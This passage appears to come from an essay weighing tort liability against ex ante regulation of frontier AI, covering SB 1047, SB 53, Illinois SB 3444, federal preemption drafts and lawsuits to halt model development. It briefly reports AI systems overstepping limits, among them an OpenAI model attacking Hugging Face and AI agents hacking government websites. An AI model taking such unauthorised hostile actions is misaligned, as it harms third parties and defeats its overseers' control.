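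In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan withdraws half of a sentence he wrote in the Wall Street Journal. He still writes that understanding of AI safety is at an early stage, but adds that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". His evidence includes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back from the public because it was so good at hacking, and the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had also said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them could.

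He concludes that society urgently needs ex ante regulation, partly because liability discourages developers from looking for harm. He would still keep liability as a backstop in case the industry captures its regulators or the regulators aren't competent enough.

Ramakrishnan preferred liability while he thought the dangerous capabilities lay in the future, but decided it wasn't enough once he thought they were arriving. His change of view is awkward for the claim that liability works whatever the size of the risk. If liability adjusts by itself, more dangerous models should mean larger expected damages, which should make developers more careful without a change in policy.

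His change of view doesn't refute the argument, though. Some of his reasons have little to do with how dangerous the models are. Developers have reason to avoid finding evidence of small harms as well as large ones, so he might have come to want outside inspectors even if AI had stayed fairly harmless. Hanson claimed only that his policy would do well across a wide range of risks, which is compatible with adding other policies later. Weil, who has seen the same incidents, still prefers liability.

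The greater difficulty is political, because a sceptic might accept liability to avoid licences, but worried advocates can't promise to stop there. A sceptic who took the deal in September 2024 would have seen Ramakrishnan ask for ex ante regulation less than two years later. A confident sceptic might not mind, since Ramakrishnan asked for more only after evidence of danger had appeared, and the sceptic expected none. But a sceptic who distrusts regulators' reading of the evidence would have good reason to refuse the deal.

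People who disagree about the size of the risk may also agree that the law should help people measure it. Ball is wary of both lawsuits and regulators, and Ramakrishnan now thinks regulation is urgent, yet they took this position in a joint paper. Disclosure rules apply before any harm occurs, but they are less burdensome than a licence, and someone who expects the disclosures to be reassuring has little reason to oppose them.

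### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tested the bargain in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. An earlier version would have required developers to adopt safety plans that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. A new state agency would have written guidance on these plans, and the state could have sued a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

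In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) asked for a different bill, one that would hold developers responsible for catastrophes they caused rather than have the state decide which precautions they should take. Developers would still have to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, but they could choose what went into it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose weak plan had contributed to the catastrophe would share liability for it, even if someone else had misused the model.

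The letter argued that safety research was too new for officials to know what worked, and that the state might be wrong. It also said the change should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could ignore dangers they didn't believe in, at their own peril. This is very close to Weil's argument, and it came from a company that builds frontier models and says it takes catastrophic risk very seriously.

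But Anthropic was offering less than Weil wants. A developer with a good plan would probably owe nothing, as under ordinary negligence law. A jury would also have to decide whether the plan was good enough for the size of the danger, which brings back the camps' disagreement about risk. And the new provision would apply only to catastrophes, which a developer is least likely to be able to pay for in full.

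Legislators adopted many of the changes. They dropped the new agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but kept compulsory audits and let the attorney general ask a court for orders before then. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

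Other critics were less satisfied. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but said the bill's design still had substantial problems. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Moving it towards liability did not produce the wide agreement that Anthropic had hoped for, although the final version still contained audits and advance court orders, and a bill with only liability might have won over more people.

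Anthropic, like Ramakrishnan, supported deterrence partly because it was still early. Its August letter said more prescriptive rules could make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years, which would be between August 2026 and August 2027.

The year after it rejected a bill that tied liability to safety plans, California passed SB 53, which concentrates on disclosure. It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and leaves payment for injuries to existing tort law. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law.

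It did pass some narrower liability rules in 2025. According to Ramakrishnan, one stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. He also lists a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal products liability right to sue AI developers. Its sponsors were Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the Republican who later proposed liability for hacking by AI agents. Legislators from both parties seem fairly willing to agree on liability for harms that have already happened.

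### Bills that would block lawsuits

Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that tort liability applies unless a law provides otherwise. People who dislike AI lawsuits therefore can't rely on blocking new liability bills. They need legislation of their own, and since 2025 their allies in Congress and the states have proposed several kinds.

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Frazier supported. Weil objected that the moratorium came with nothing to replace those laws. The Senate removed it from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower bill, which would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems.

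An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do the most to weaken liability for catastrophes. It would exempt frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, even if their AI had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI backed the bill, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic opposed it, and an Anthropic representative called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

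Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that a developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish safety and transparency reports. PPC Land adds that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, probably including those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A developer could also skip the safety protocol for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated.

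A developer that was careless but not reckless could still owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion. A company with a 5% chance of causing a $10 billion harm would therefore save nothing by buying the $100 million safety programme, unless a court might call skipping it reckless.

OpenAI's support for the bill is hard to reconcile with the idea that liability costs little when the danger is small. A company that put the chance of causing a $10 billion harm at one in a million would expect the bill to save it only $10,000. Perhaps OpenAI thinks the danger is larger than that. It might equally want to reassure investors who worry about lawsuits, or fear the mistaken verdicts and legal fees that even the maker of a safe product can face.

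In Congress, the bargaining has mostly been over trading federal safety rules for limits on state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the CLAIM Act, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The largest developers would also be audited twice a year.

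House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive the draft's ban on state laws because negligence law doesn't target AI, but a state law written specifically for frontier developers, such as Rhode Island's SB 358, might not.

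By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Worried legislators would get a federal power to stop releases, and companies would get one national set of rules. Nobody in that deal is accepting liability as a way to avoid deciding how dangerous AI is, because officials would have to judge the danger before blocking a model.

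Democrats have also pursued both liability and regulation. In October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and on the same day the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both parties can say they support AI liability, but many of the Democrats want it in addition to regulation, while the White House wants it largely as a replacement for new rules.

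### Suing for a halt

Some worried advocates have asked a court to halt new models rather than to award money. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 to stop them from developing or deploying new models.

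The case relies on California's unfair competition law, under which private plaintiffs can't recover damages anyway. The nonprofits argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They also say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint cites past incidents, such as AI systems attacking government websites, and the harm that future systems might do.

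The complaint also quotes the companies' own leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, yet his company still builds frontier models, though he has also voiced support for slowing down. Someone who believes his estimate may well want a court order rather than a claim for damages after the harm is done.

Such an order is about the least robust policy available by Hanson's test. It would cost the companies and their users the same enormous amount whether the danger was one in four or one in a million, and a judge would have to choose between those estimates before the worst harm had happened. A sceptic who agrees that companies should compensate injured people has no reason to accept a halt.

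Several states are asking for a mixture of the two. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, though its agents' hacking incidents may have influenced that decision more than the lawsuit did. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want financial penalties and an order stopping it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, and AI researchers have not agreed on an answer.
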